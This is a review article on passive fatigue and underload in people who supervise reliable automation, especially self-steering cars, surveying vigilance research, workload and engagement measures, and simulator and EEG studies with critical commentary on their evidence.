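# Passive fatigue and underload from supervising reliable automation

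## From doing a task to watching a machine do it

Passive fatigue is a tired, disengaged state that some psychologists attribute to monitoring a system while rarely or never acting on it. For example, a driver on a motorway whose car steers itself and controls its own speed may have no reason to touch the wheel or pedals for an hour. The driver must still watch the road throughout, because the car may fail to detect a hazard such as a stopped lorry, and then only the driver can prevent a crash. According to the passive fatigue hypothesis, this watching tires the driver, who loses energy and interest rather than feeling the strain of hard work. Control-room operators, pilots and others who supervise machines that seldom fail are in a similar position.

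Automation can greatly reduce how often a driver has to act. *Fatigue States are Multidimensional* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2007) cites an estimate that an hour of driving on an American interstate takes more than 1,000 changes of acceleration and about as many steering adjustments. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, cites an analysis of one automated vehicle that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At 65 miles an hour, that is one intervention every two to four hours, so most one-hour drives would require none.

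### Two kinds of fatigue

*Active and Passive Fatigue States* (Desmond and Hancock, 2001) introduced the distinction between active and passive fatigue. Active fatigue results from "continuous and prolonged, task-related psychomotor adjustment" (quoted in Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013, *Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving*), such as the constant small corrections that keep a vehicle in its lane. Passive fatigue develops under "system monitoring with either rare or even no overt perceptual-motor requirements". Desmond and Hancock expected it to build up over hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all".

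Both definitions name a cause rather than a set of symptoms, so "passive fatigue" can refer to the conditions of the task or to the state of the person. A researcher who seats someone in a self-steering car for half an hour has certainly produced the conditions, but needs separate evidence that the person is in a distinct state and not just bored or sleepy.

Active fatigue is the familiar kind on the road because car drivers, truckers and motorcyclists all make adjustments from moment to moment. Desmond and Hancock predicted that automation would radically shift drivers' fatigue from active to passive. Passive fatigue may not even require automation, since a truck driver using cruise control on a straight, empty highway also has little to do (Saxby et al., 2013).

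If Desmond and Hancock are right, reducing a driver's work relieves only active fatigue, and could replace it with passive fatigue if the driver must go on watching. On an older view, fatigue comes from the strain of prolonged heavy work, which suggests that a machine that takes away work also takes away fatigue. Car makers promoted automation as a safety feature because it lightens the driver's load. Some evidence supports the older view, since professional drivers with heavier workloads are more vulnerable to fatigue, and long periods of high workload can impair sustained attention. An early hint that too little work might also be a problem came from a 2002 simulator study by Matthews and Desmond, in which tired drivers steered worse on straight stretches but not on curves, where they had more to do.

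In this research, "workload" means how much a task demands of a person relative to what that person can give. Underload is workload so low that performance or alertness suffers. McWilliams and Ward describe the relation between workload and performance as an inverted U, with poor performance at both ends and good performance somewhere in the middle. They argue that when workload is too low, the driver has so little arousal (general bodily and mental activation) that he or she disengages from the task. Task engagement is narrower than arousal because it consists of energy, interest and concentration directed at the task. A frightened passenger, for example, may be highly aroused without any task engagement.

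### From the radar watch to the control room

Research on watching for rare events began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated it in the laboratory.

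Mackworth used a clock face with a single hand in place of a radar screen. *Sustained attention under thermal stress* (Hancock, 1986) describes the hand as jumping once a second, with 100 jumps to a full revolution. Occasionally it made a double jump, which the observer had to report. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then declined more gradually for the rest of the two-hour session.

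Vigilance is the ability to stay alert to such signals over a long period, and the vigilance decrement is the drop in detection, or the slowing of responses, as time on watch increases. Many later experiments found the decrement with other tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, reports that Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the session, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

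Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An observer who misses a double jump late in the session may have become worse at telling it from a single one, or may have grown more reluctant to report a doubtful case. The observer may also have been looking away or thinking about something else. Some early investigators linked reluctance with slow-paced tasks and loss of sensitivity with fast ones, but researchers have recently challenged the link with sensitivity, partly because inattention can produce much the same figures. For the driver of a self-steering car, inattention is probably the most important of these possibilities, because a stopped lorry is easy to recognise when the driver is looking at it.

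Automation becomes harder to monitor as its reliability, the share of occasions on which it does its job without needing correction, increases. Failures become rarer, and people detect rare signals less accurately and more slowly than frequent ones. Several experiments in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that observers who start with rare signals continue to do worse than others even after the signals become frequent.

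In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) applied these findings to industrial plants where automatic systems ran normal production and operators stood by in case something went wrong. Her central irony is that designers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and should be left to an automatic alarm, which leaves open who will notice when the alarm fails. She also argued that operators would monitor poorly once the automation had run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log would not solve this, since people can copy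 down readings without taking them in.

The clock results don't justify the word "impossible", since they show a loss of only about 10 percent. But a decline of that size may still be too much where one miss can cause a disaster.

Bainbridge worried chiefly about skills that decay without practice, and she did not propose a special kind of fatigue. But she described the job as "very boring but very responsible", and she knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much operators value their skill, though they may also have wanted something to do. In *Ironies of Automation*, the retired accident investigator Barry Strauch (2017) found the problems she had raised still unresolved about 35 years later.

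Hancock and Warm (1989), in *A dynamic model of stress and sustained attention*, moved the focus from missed signals to the condition of the watcher. Stress research had often looked at conditions around the task, such as heat or noise. Hancock and Warm treated the demand for sustained attention as a primary source of stress, and their model allowed for trouble from too little demand as well as too much. In 2001 Desmond and Hancock distinguished active from passive fatigue. May and Baldwin concluded from this distinction in 2009 that reducing workload may relieve only active fatigue, and that passive fatigue calls for different countermeasures. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) kept the two kinds and considered fatigue from lack of sleep alongside them.

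### What each level of automation requires

By then cars that could steer themselves were on sale, and the question no longer mainly concerned control rooms. The usual scale for these cars comes from SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation).

At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person in the driver's seat is still driving and "must constantly supervise", in the SAE wording that the education campaign PAVE (2026) reproduces. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives and monitors the road itself, so the person does not have to monitor it but must take over when the car issues a request. The driver may also have to take over without a request, for instance after a mechanical failure, according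 to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*. Such situations are rare and do not mean that a Level 3 driver has to supervise the car.

This difference determines who can have passive fatigue under the 2001 definition. A Level 2 driver fits the definition exactly, but a Level 3 driver who is reading a book has no monitoring to do, and any slowness in taking over may be due to the book. Researchers have not always separated the two levels. McWilliams and Ward group Levels 1 to 3 together and write that drivers must monitor the vehicle at all of them, although their table lists monitoring at Level 3 as the system's job. The instructions given to participants are a better guide than the level label. In the simulator experiments of Saxby and colleagues (2013), for example, the automation was complete but participants had to watch for a failure signal, so their task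 resembled Level 2.

### Three ways of measuring the state

The Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ) is the main instrument for task engagement. In the version that Saxby and colleagues (2007) used, people answer 96 items about their mood, motivation and thinking before a drive and again after it. The answers give three overall scores:

- task engagement, from energy, motivation and concentration
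- distress, from tension, unpleasant mood and low confidence
- worry, from self-focus, low self-esteem and intruding thoughts

Researchers express the scores in standard deviations of a large reference sample, so a change of −1 in engagement would take an average person down to about the lowest sixth of that sample. Passive fatigue should show as a large fall in engagement, and active fatigue as a rise in distress with a smaller fall in engagement. People fill in the questionnaire only before and after the drive, so it cannot show when during the drive a change happened. McWilliams and Ward add that answering it beforehand may make people more aware of their own state.

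The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. During a task or just after it, a person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, performance and frustration. In the original procedure the person also goes through all 15 pairs of these six dimensions and picks from each pair the one that matters more to his or her idea of workload. The number of times a dimension wins is its weight *w*, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings *r*:

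overall workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average, as Saxby and colleagues (2013) did on a scale from 0 to 10. It is unclear whether this makes the measure less sensitive. In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) surveyed 29 studies that compared the two methods. The plain average was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in some and equally sensitive in others.

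In studies of automated driving, researchers usually read a low score on the NASA Task Load Index as a sign of underload, but the ratings are relative, so it is hard to say how low is too low. Hart, who developed the index, thought for the same reason that the field was far from a general "redline" above which workload is too high. She also noted that boredom can lead people to report very high workload on a vigilance task that looks undemanding, so a supervisor with almost nothing to do may also report high workload.

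In the detection-response task, a light, sound or vibration comes every three to five seconds during the drive, and the driver responds by pressing a button attached to a finger. A press between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal counts as a hit, and researchers look at the hit rate and response times (Stojmenova and Sodnik, 2018, *Detection-Response Task*). The international standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), is mainly for measuring how much attention a side activity such as a phone conversation takes up. Slow responses mean high load in that setting, but low alertness in research on passive fatigue. Response times alone cannot distinguish the two, so interpreting them depends on what else the driver was doing and on the other measures.

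The task may also affect what it measures. One signal every four seconds is 900 an hour, which is a fair amount of activity for someone who is supposed to be underloaded. McWilliams and Ward suggest that frequent signals could keep drivers alert and hide a decrement that would otherwise appear.

### The proposed chain

The hypothesis is that reliable automation lowers demand until the supervisor has almost nothing to do, which reduces task engagement. A less engaged person looks less at the automation and its surroundings to check that it is working correctly, and so notices a failure later or not at all. Because checking was nearly the only activity left in the job, doing less of it lowers demand further, which deepens the fatigue and weakens checking again. This last step would make the process a loop, but it does not follow from the others. A person might check less and then settle at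 a steady, somewhat duller level. A person might also check less simply because they trust the machine, without being tired.

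## Simulator experiments that separate passive from active fatigue

Supporters of the passive fatigue hypothesis have to show that supervising automation puts people in a different state from ordinary driving, and that people in this state handle emergencies worse. Researchers first looked for this evidence in driving simulators, where they can safely expose every participant to the same road and hazard.

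### Recovery after an automation failure

Desmond, Hancock and Monette (1998), in *Fatigue and Automation Induced Impairments in Simulated Driving Performance*, had 40 people complete two 40-minute drives in a simulator at the University of Minnesota. They steered and controlled the speed themselves in one drive, while in the other the car did both and they kept their hands off the wheel. The car drifted towards the edge of its lane three times in each drive (early, midway and late). A gust of wind caused each drift in the manual drive, and a failure of the automation caused equally large drifts in the automated drive. After each failure, the driver had to control the car for three minutes until the automation came back.

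The researchers measured recovery by heading error, the average angle between the road's direction and the car's. In the first 20 seconds, heading error was clearly larger after an automation failure than after a gust. This could be partly because drivers had to move their hands back to the wheel, so the researchers ran a second study in which 11 drivers kept their hands on the wheel while the automation steered. Even these drivers made larger errors after a failure than after a gust.

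Fatigue was probably not the cause. The drivers recovered worse from the early failure as well as the later ones, and the researchers do not report that the gap widened over the drive, as it should have if fatigue was building up. A simpler explanation is that a gust disturbs a car the driver is already controlling, whereas after a failure the driver must first notice that the automation has stopped steering.

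Questionnaire answers were also similar for the two drives. After both, people reported less energy, motivation and concentration, and more boredom and tension. The only difference the researchers highlight is that the manual drive caused more physical fatigue. They concluded that monitoring an automated car may be just as tiring and stressful as a long, monotonous drive. That is notable for a task with so little to do, but it is not evidence of a separate kind of fatigue. The design may have hidden a difference, because the three failures interrupted the monitoring with about nine minutes of steering.

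### Wind gusts, automation and normal driving

Saxby and colleagues (2013) added a condition with too much work, which let them compare the two supposed kinds of fatigue directly. In their first study, 108 students at the University of Cincinnati drove the same simulated road in one of three ways. One group faced frequent gusts of wind and had to keep correcting the steering and speed, which was meant to cause active fatigue. In the passive fatigue group, the car did all the driving while participants watched two red diamonds in the top corners of the screen. They had to press the turn signal if either diamond changed into a downward arrow, which indicated an automation failure. The automation never failed. A control group drove normally, without gusts.

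Within each group, people drove for 10, 30 or 50 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 12 people to each of the nine combinations. The road had hills, curves and oncoming traffic, but no other vehicles in the driver's lane. To limit boredom, the researchers changed the roadside scenery every 10 minutes. They also took away phones and watches.

Besides the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire and the NASA Task Load Index, participants answered questions about how they had seen the task and coped with it. Their rating of how "stimulating" the drive was, for instance, counted towards a score for challenge. The coping questions distinguished between working hard at the task, dealing with one's own emotions (such as blaming oneself for getting upset) and mentally avoiding the task. The table compares the two experimental groups with normal drivers, with results averaged over the three durations.

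| Measure | Wind gusts | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | higher | lower |
| Task engagement after the drive | higher | lower |
| Distress after the drive | higher | no clear difference |
| Challenge | higher | lower |
| Threat | higher | no clear difference |
| Feeling that the task was uncontrollable | higher | no clear difference |
| Task-focused coping | higher | no clear difference |
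| Emotion-focused coping | higher | no clear difference |
| Avoidance | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Engagement fell in all three groups, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. It fell most in the automation group, which had the lowest workload, and least in the group exposed to gusts. If fatigue were simply the strain of hard work, this order would have been reversed.

Saxby and colleagues express the size of these effects as partial eta squared, which relates the variation due to an effect to the variation that remains unexplained:

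partial eta squared = effect variation / (effect variation + unexplained variation)

The effect size for the change in engagement from before the drive to after it was .74 with full automation, .32 in normal driving and .14 with gusts. The .74 means that the fall was large compared with the variation in change between individuals, not that engagement fell by 74 percent. The underlying statistics imply that the average fall in the automation group was about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, so nearly everyone in that group probably lost some engagement.

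Distress rose by an average of 0.93 standard deviations across all three groups. It rose most in the gust group, while the automation group ended up about as distressed as the normal drivers. Much as Desmond and Hancock had predicted, people who steered against the gusts were stressed and kept trying, while people who watched the automation lost interest and energy without becoming especially distressed.

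It is less clear that both patterns are fatigue. After the drive, the gust group was more engaged than the normal drivers and reported more effort. Saxby and colleagues write that the gusts were as stressful as they were fatiguing. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that automation and hard driving have different effects than that there are two kinds of fatigue. Hard driving might cause real fatigue only after several hours, and the researchers warn that active fatigue could then be more dangerous than their short drives suggest.

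Normal drivers found the task challenging at 10 minutes, but by 50 minutes their challenge scores had fallen to about the automation group's level. An uneventful drive seems to become dull whether or not the person is steering, and automation may mainly bring on the dullness sooner.

In an earlier report on the same research, Saxby and colleagues (2007) described a rapid fall in engagement over the first 10 minutes of automation, followed by a slower decline. This pattern is uncertain because a different 12 people were tested at each duration, so the data do not show how any one person's engagement changed over a 50-minute drive. The apparent difference in timing between the three groups was also not statistically significant.

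The 2007 report also includes results from the Driver Fatigue Questionnaire, which the team was then developing partly from interviews with truck drivers. Confusion and distractibility, measured by items such as "I catch myself daydreaming", increased most with automation and decreased slightly with gusts, which fits the idea that supervisors' attention wanders. However, the questionnaire's boredom scale correlated at −.68 with task engagement. Saxby and colleagues thought the two might be redundant, so a low engagement score may just reflect boredom.

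### An emergency after the automated drive

Saxby and colleagues (2013) added an emergency to their second study because a person can feel disengaged and still react well. They recruited 168 students and used the same three conditions, with drives of 10 or 30 minutes and 28 people in each combination of condition and duration. The 2007 report instead gives 180 participants, with 30 in each combination. The researchers made the gusts stronger and added tunnels, beaches and bicycle races to keep the normal drivers interested.

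After the main drive, the gusts stopped and the automation switched off, so all participants had the same task of driving manually for four minutes on a flat, straight road. About two and a half minutes in, a parked van pulled out in front of the car.

Drivers who had been supervising the automation took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, significantly longer than normal drivers (1.22 seconds) and drivers from the gust condition (1.16 seconds). The supervising drivers took an average of 1.02 seconds to steer away from the van, compared with 0.65 seconds for the gust group. Individual steering times varied widely, and the paper reports a significant difference in steering time only between these two groups.

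The difference in braking between supervisors and normal drivers was 0.16 seconds. At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so the extra distance before the driver touches the brake is

27.8 m/s × 0.16 s ≈ 4.4 m

or about the length of a car. This can matter a good deal in a real emergency. Suppose that a normal driver would have stopped just short of an obstacle, braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver who starts to brake 4.4 metres later would reach the same obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 4.4) ≈ 8.4 m/s, or about 30 km/h.

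But the gap of 0.16 seconds is about half a standard deviation, so many supervisors braked sooner than many normal drivers. The averages for braking also leave out 11 people who never used the brake, and those for steering leave out 22 who never used the steering. If most of these people had been supervising, the averages understate the harm from automation, but the paper does not report how many were in each group.

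Most drivers in every group hit the van. Drivers in the gust condition avoided it most often and the supervisors least often, a difference that was statistically significant with both durations combined. The researchers could not include duration in their test because some categories had too few people. None of the 28 people who had supervised the automation for 30 minutes avoided the van, but it was so hard to avoid that crashes are a crude measure of alertness.

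The supervisors kept to their lane better than the gust group. In the two minutes before the van appeared (leaving out the first 30 seconds of manual driving), their lane position varied about 16 percent less. Saxby and colleagues suggest that steadier steering does not always mean better driving, because a very steady course may reflect limited attention and drivers who make more small movements may be readier to react. The gust group may also have kept correcting out of habit after the wind dropped. In either case, a monitoring system that measured alertness only by lane position would have missed the supervisors' slower reactions.

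The questionnaire results were weaker than in the first study. Supervisors were less engaged than the gust group but did not differ significantly from the normal drivers, even though they braked more slowly. Distress rose by a similar amount in all groups. One reason may be that everyone answered after the same manual stretch and encounter with the van, and a near miss or a crash could easily have upset people in all groups. The researchers doubt that the emergency changed engagement much, since the average score after 30 minutes was nearly the same in both studies (−0.30 and −0.35).

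The livelier scenery seems to have had some effect. According to the 2007 report, engagement held up better after 10 minutes than in the first study, but the loss after 30 minutes of automation was about as large as before.

### Whether the slow reactions came from fatigue

Saxby and colleagues measured reactions after the automation had switched off, so the supervisors differed from the other drivers in more than fatigue. They had not steered or touched the pedals for up to half an hour, and had only just started driving again. This change could explain their slow braking. For example, they might have kept a foot further from the brake, or not yet resumed checking the roadside for hazards.

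The lane-keeping results are some evidence against this explanation. The supervisors steered unsteadily for the first 30 seconds of the manual stretch, but then held their lane at least as well as the others, so their steering had apparently recovered well before the van pulled out. They may not have recovered in other ways, because a driver can hold a lane on a straight, empty road without looking out for parked vans.

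The monitoring task may have made this worse. The supervisors had to watch two diamonds in the corners of the screen, and nothing on the road required a response from them. The driver of a real partly automated car has to watch the road. Some participants may have got used to looking at the wrong part of the screen, in which case the experiment's design would partly explain their slow reactions.

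Duration provides a better test because fatigue should increase with time, at least at first, whereas people have to readjust to driving after any period of automation. If fatigue is responsible, reactions should therefore be slower after 30 minutes of supervision than after 10. The researchers compared both durations and report that condition affected braking and steering times, but they report no effect of duration and no sign that a longer drive slowed the supervisors in particular. The crashes are weak evidence for fatigue, since people avoided the van more often after 10 minutes than after 30. But this was true of the whole sample, not just the supervisors, and the researchers did not test the difference.

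The speed of the mood change raises a similar doubt. Desmond and Hancock wrote in *Active and passive fatigue states* that passive fatigue develops over several hours, but much of the loss of engagement in the first study occurred within 10 minutes. Some of that early loss may have been disappointment at learning that the car would drive itself. The students arrived with higher engagement and lower distress than the reference sample, and Saxby and colleagues suspect that they were looking forward to the simulator.

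Passive fatigue could still set in quickly. The vigilance decrement, a weakening of attention when little happens, also begins within minutes. Saxby and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Reinerman and colleagues, in which blood flow to the brain slowed over a monotonous 36-minute simulated drive, and interpret the slowing as a loss of alertness. Disappointment is a less likely explanation for slower blood flow than for a questionnaire score. But the drop in engagement at 10 minutes is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. The further decline over longer drives is stronger evidence, and it also occurred in normal driving.

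The coping scores help to rule out the possibility that the supervisors deliberately stopped trying. Supervisors reported about as much effort as normal drivers and no more avoidance, whereas ordinary laboratory vigilance tasks make people try less and avoid the task more. However, the scores are self-reports, and some supervisors may not have admitted to giving up. The scores are also less informative about effort that people withdraw without noticing, which some theories of fatigue allow.

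Saxby and colleagues note that their two fatigue conditions need not correspond to two discrete states of mind. Drivers might instead vary by degrees on several dimensions, such as effort, distress and interest. All the participants were students, and none drove for more than an hour, so the results may not carry over to older or professional drivers, or to real traffic.

### What later experiments repeated

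The same research group repeated the emergency test with more conditions. In *Fatigue and Secondary Media Impacts in the Automated Vehicle* (2023), 180 students at the same university completed a 45-minute drive. For the first 40 minutes, one third drove manually, one third steered while the simulator controlled their speed, and one third had full automation. In each group, some people answered trivia questions or talked on a phone for two 10-minute periods. Everyone then drove manually, and a van pulled out a little over two minutes later.

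Drivers again braked later after either kind of automation than after manual driving. Ten of the 60 drivers with automatic speed control and 13 of the 60 with full automation did not brake at all, compared with 3 of the 60 manual drivers. This makes it more likely that the averages in the 2013 paper understated the problem, since they also left out people who had not braked. The difference in crashes did not appear again. Of the 180 drivers, 118 hit the van, with similar numbers in each of the three groups.

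Automation also did not make people more fatigued. Tiredness rose by 1.13 standard deviations over the drive, a large increase, but it rose about as much in manual driving as in automated driving. The same was true of confusion, which had increased most with automation in the 2007 studies. Automation affected only the muscular fatigue scale, where full automation reduced scores.

The researchers suggest that fatigue develops faster with automation but reaches the same maximum, and that manual drivers had therefore become just as tired after 45 minutes. That may be right, although the differences in timing in the original study were not significant. But if both groups were equally tired by the end, tiredness cannot explain why the manual drivers braked sooner, which is a problem for the hypothesis.

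Individual differences did not support the link either. People who reported more tiredness were no slower to brake, and people who reported more confusion were faster. The researchers tentatively suggest that confused drivers braked on impulse, before they had properly assessed the situation. Participants also filled in the Dundee questionnaire, but the paper does not report the results, so it is unclear whether task engagement predicted braking any better than tiredness did.

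The drivers with automatic speed control braked late even though they had steered for the whole 40 minutes rather than mostly monitoring. Like the full automation group, they had not used the pedals, which fits the view that drivers brake slowly because they are still readjusting. The researchers instead regard the delay as a fatigue effect that outlasts the takeover, because drivers typically need only 2 to 5 seconds to take over safely, and the van came about two minutes after the automation had switched off. However, a driver might be able to take over safely without being ready to brake as fast as someone who has been using the pedals all along.

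A few results from the group's other experiments count against readjustment as the full explanation. *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, a set of slides by Matthews, summarises a study in which people answered text messages while the car drove itself. Texting did not keep their feet near the pedals, yet they responded faster in the emergency than people who had only supervised the automation. Supervising without another activity therefore seems to have slowed people down. But texting also lowered engagement and raised distress, so the people who responded faster were not the more engaged ones. Phone conversations and trivia games limited the loss of engagement but did not speed up responses.

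Taken at face value, these results mean that task engagement and reaction speed can change independently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that automation slows reactions by reducing engagement. The questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect the relevant change, or automation may slow reactions in some other way.

The slow braking result looks fairly reliable, at least in this laboratory. According to the 2023 paper, *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* also found it among drivers who could choose when to use automation. But these studies are not independent replications, because they share researchers, a student population and much of their method, including a sudden emergency soon after manual driving resumes. The group had also already published part of the 2023 paper's data in 2014.

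### The missing passenger

None of the main experiments included a group that rode in the automated car with no duty to monitor it. Their results therefore can't separate the effect on supervisors of having to stay watchful from the effect of just sitting still in front of a dull scene. This is a serious gap because the definition of passive fatigue requires a monitoring task.

The comparison would be easy to make with the same simulator. One group would supervise the automation as before, and another would watch the same road as passengers, with no signal to look for. Both would then drive manually and meet the van. The passengers would have to know in advance that they might drive, because otherwise surprise alone could slow them down. If supervisors lost more engagement and reacted more slowly than passengers, the duty to monitor would be causing some of the harm. If the two groups did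 equally badly, idleness or the return to manual control would be enough to explain the result. Passengers might even do worse, since glancing occasionally at the diamonds could have helped keep the supervisors awake.

A third group could supervise the automation for only a minute or two before taking over. They would also have to get used to the pedals and the road again, but would have had almost no time to become tired. Any extra delay after 30 minutes of supervision, compared with this group, would be much better evidence of fatigue than a delay compared with people who had been driving throughout.

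## Telling passive fatigue from sleepiness, boredom and complacency

Someone who reacts slowly after watching a reliable machine for half an hour may just be sleepy or bored, or may trust the machine so much that they have stopped looking at it. If one of these explanations is enough, "passive fatigue" is just another name for a state we already recognize.

Sleepiness is a tendency to fall asleep. *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue* summarises the "two-process model", in which sleepiness depends on a need for sleep that grows with hours awake and on the body's internal clock. Boredom is an unpleasant wish to be doing something else, and a bored person can be wide awake and restless. Complacency means checking automation less than its failure risk warrants, usually out of trust, and even a fresh operator can be complacent.

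The states differ in what should cause them and what should end them:

| State | Main cause | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive fatigue | long monitoring with almost nothing to do | a change of task, perhaps after a delay |
| Sleepiness | lack of sleep, or the time of day | sleep |
| Boredom | an uninteresting task | something interesting to do |
| Complacency | trust in the machine | a reason to distrust it |

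Passive fatigue should therefore appear even in well-rested people at a time of day when they are normally alert. Unlike boredom, it should last for a while after the dull task ends. Unlike complacency, it should slow people down even when they are looking in the right place. In practice, these states can cause one another. A dull task can bring out sleepiness that a busy person would not have noticed, and an operator who trusts the machine may relax and doze off.

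### What bodily measures can distinguish

People can misjudge their own state, and asking them about it interrupts the task, so many researchers measure the body instead. Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltage changes at the scalp, which researchers divide into frequency bands. The power in a band is the strength of the changes at those frequencies. Three bands matter here:

- theta, about 4 to 8 cycles a second (Hz), which tends to strengthen when people become drowsy but also when they work hard
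- alpha, about 8 to 12 Hz, which is strong in people resting with their eyes closed and usually weaker during a demanding task
- beta, about 13 to 30 Hz, which some researchers link to the effort of staying alert

PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eye closure", measures how much a person's eyes are closed over a period such as a minute. Pupil size changes with mental effort and light. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, tends to be higher when the body is relaxed.

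*Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring*, a 2026 systematic review, lists how several of these measures change in different states, but its fatigue column does not separate passive from active fatigue.

| Measure | Fatigue | Drowsiness | High workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha power | usually rises | rises | rises or falls, depending on brain region |
| Theta power | rises | rises | rises |
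| Eye closure | rises | above 80 percent in microsleeps | no result listed |
| Pupil size | shrinks | no result listed | grows |

Alpha power, theta power and eye closure rise in both fatigue and drowsiness, so a rise in any of them cannot distinguish the two. Pupil size may help distinguish too little work from too much, but only under constant lighting. None of these signals measures trust, so detecting complacency requires a record of where people look and what they believe about the machine.

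Dello Iacono, Guinti and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Neurophysiological Correlates of Mental Fatigue in Both Monotonous and Demanding Driving Conditions*, tested whether an alpha measure developed for passive fatigue also registers active fatigue. Nineteen people drove a simulator manually for 10 minutes on an empty ring road, 10 minutes in a busy city, and 5 minutes in the same city while doing a memory task. The researchers calculated

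index = alpha power during the drive / highest alpha power at rest with eyes closed

using electrodes towards the back of the head. A value near 1 means that the driver's alpha activity resembles that of someone resting with closed eyes.

In all three drives, the index peaked well above its level in the first minute of the monotonous drive. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the researchers compared the highest of about 13 one-minute readings in each longer drive with a single reading. The highest of 13 noisy readings will usually exceed a single one even if nothing has changed. Their recordings at rest between the drives avoid this problem, and in those the index was higher after the second and third drives than at the start.

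An index that rises with both kinds of fatigue could be useful in a drowsiness alarm, but it cannot identify passive fatigue. It may not have measured two kinds of fatigue at all, because the participants reported growing sleepiness and the sessions took place just after lunch, when many people are sleepy anyway. Heart rate and its variability increased in the busy city but not significantly on the empty road, so Dello Iacono and colleagues concluded that these measures reflect workload more than fatigue.

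### An hour of monitoring and an hour of steering

*Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) compared monitoring with manual driving. Each of 28 participants spent an hour supervising a self-steering car in a simulator and another hour steering it themselves, in varying order. In both drives, the road was dark and the simulator kept the speed at 80 km/h. When steering, participants had to correct for gusts of wind every 12 to 15 seconds. In both drives, they also had to press a button whenever a parked car stuck out into their lane.

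Alpha power was 1.91 decibels higher during monitoring. Decibels are logarithmic, so the ratio is

10^(1.91/10) ≈ 1.55

or about 55 percent more power. Beta power was about 17 percent higher and theta power about 14 percent higher. Participants' eyes were also more closed when they monitored. A second, smaller set of electrodes, worn on the face and around the ear, showed higher power in the same three bands.

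If monitoring gradually tires people, these differences should start small and grow. Alpha and beta power increased over the hour in both drives, but the gap between them did not widen significantly. The gap in theta power widened with one set of electrodes but not the other. In the first 10 minutes, eye closure was already more than two and a half times as high in the monitoring drive. This suggests that much of the difference came directly from the task, since a person who has to steer against gusts is likely to keep their eyes open and their alpha power low from the start.

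Eye closure is the best evidence for a build-up. The gap in eye closure was more than twice as large in the last 10 minutes as in the first, although it did not grow steadily. Scanlon and colleagues tested the gap in each 10-minute period but did not test whether it widened.

The questionnaires showed less difference. Participants rated the workload of monitoring lower than that of manual driving, but they did not report significantly more sleepiness or less engagement afterwards. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that people were drowsier than they realised. Participants may also have judged their state correctly, and the bodily measures may mainly have picked up the difference between steering and not steering.

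Performance hardly suffered, with participants judging about 99 percent of the parked cars correctly in both drives. When monitoring, they at first responded a little faster than when driving manually, then slowed to about the same level, but the difference was not significant in any 10-minute period. A parked car appeared about every 5 seconds, so this task, like a detection-response task, may itself have helped keep people alert.

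### Slower detection after half an hour

In *Electrophysiological frequency domain analysis of driver passive fatigue under automated driving conditions*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) assigned 48 drivers to four groups of 12. Each group either drove manually or supervised automation for an hour, on either a straight, empty highway or a varied route through towns and tunnels. About once a minute, a picture appeared at the side of the scene, and the driver had to press the brake.

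Supervisors and manual drivers responded equally fast in the first 10 minutes, although their accuracy already differed. Between minutes 30 and 40, the supervisors took 1.77 seconds to respond and the manual drivers 1.41 seconds. The supervisors also responded correctly to 81 percent of the pictures, compared with 93 percent for the manual drivers. Readjusting to manual control could explain the slow braking in the experiments by Saxby and colleagues, but here the automation was still running. If the supervisors had been slow only because their feet were off the pedals, they should have been slow from the start, although they may have moved their feet further away as they relaxed.

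The supervisors also had higher alpha power than the manual drivers between minutes 30 and 40 on the highway, but not on the varied route. This suggests that automation lowers alertness mainly when the scene is also dull.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues concluded that passive fatigue begins after about 40 minutes. But the differences in speed, accuracy and alpha power were not significant between minutes 40 and 50, then were significant again in the last 10 minutes. Fatigue that deepens steadily should not disappear for 10 minutes. Participants stopped every 10 minutes to fill in a workload questionnaire, so the breaks may have revived them, though it is unclear why only one break would have done so.

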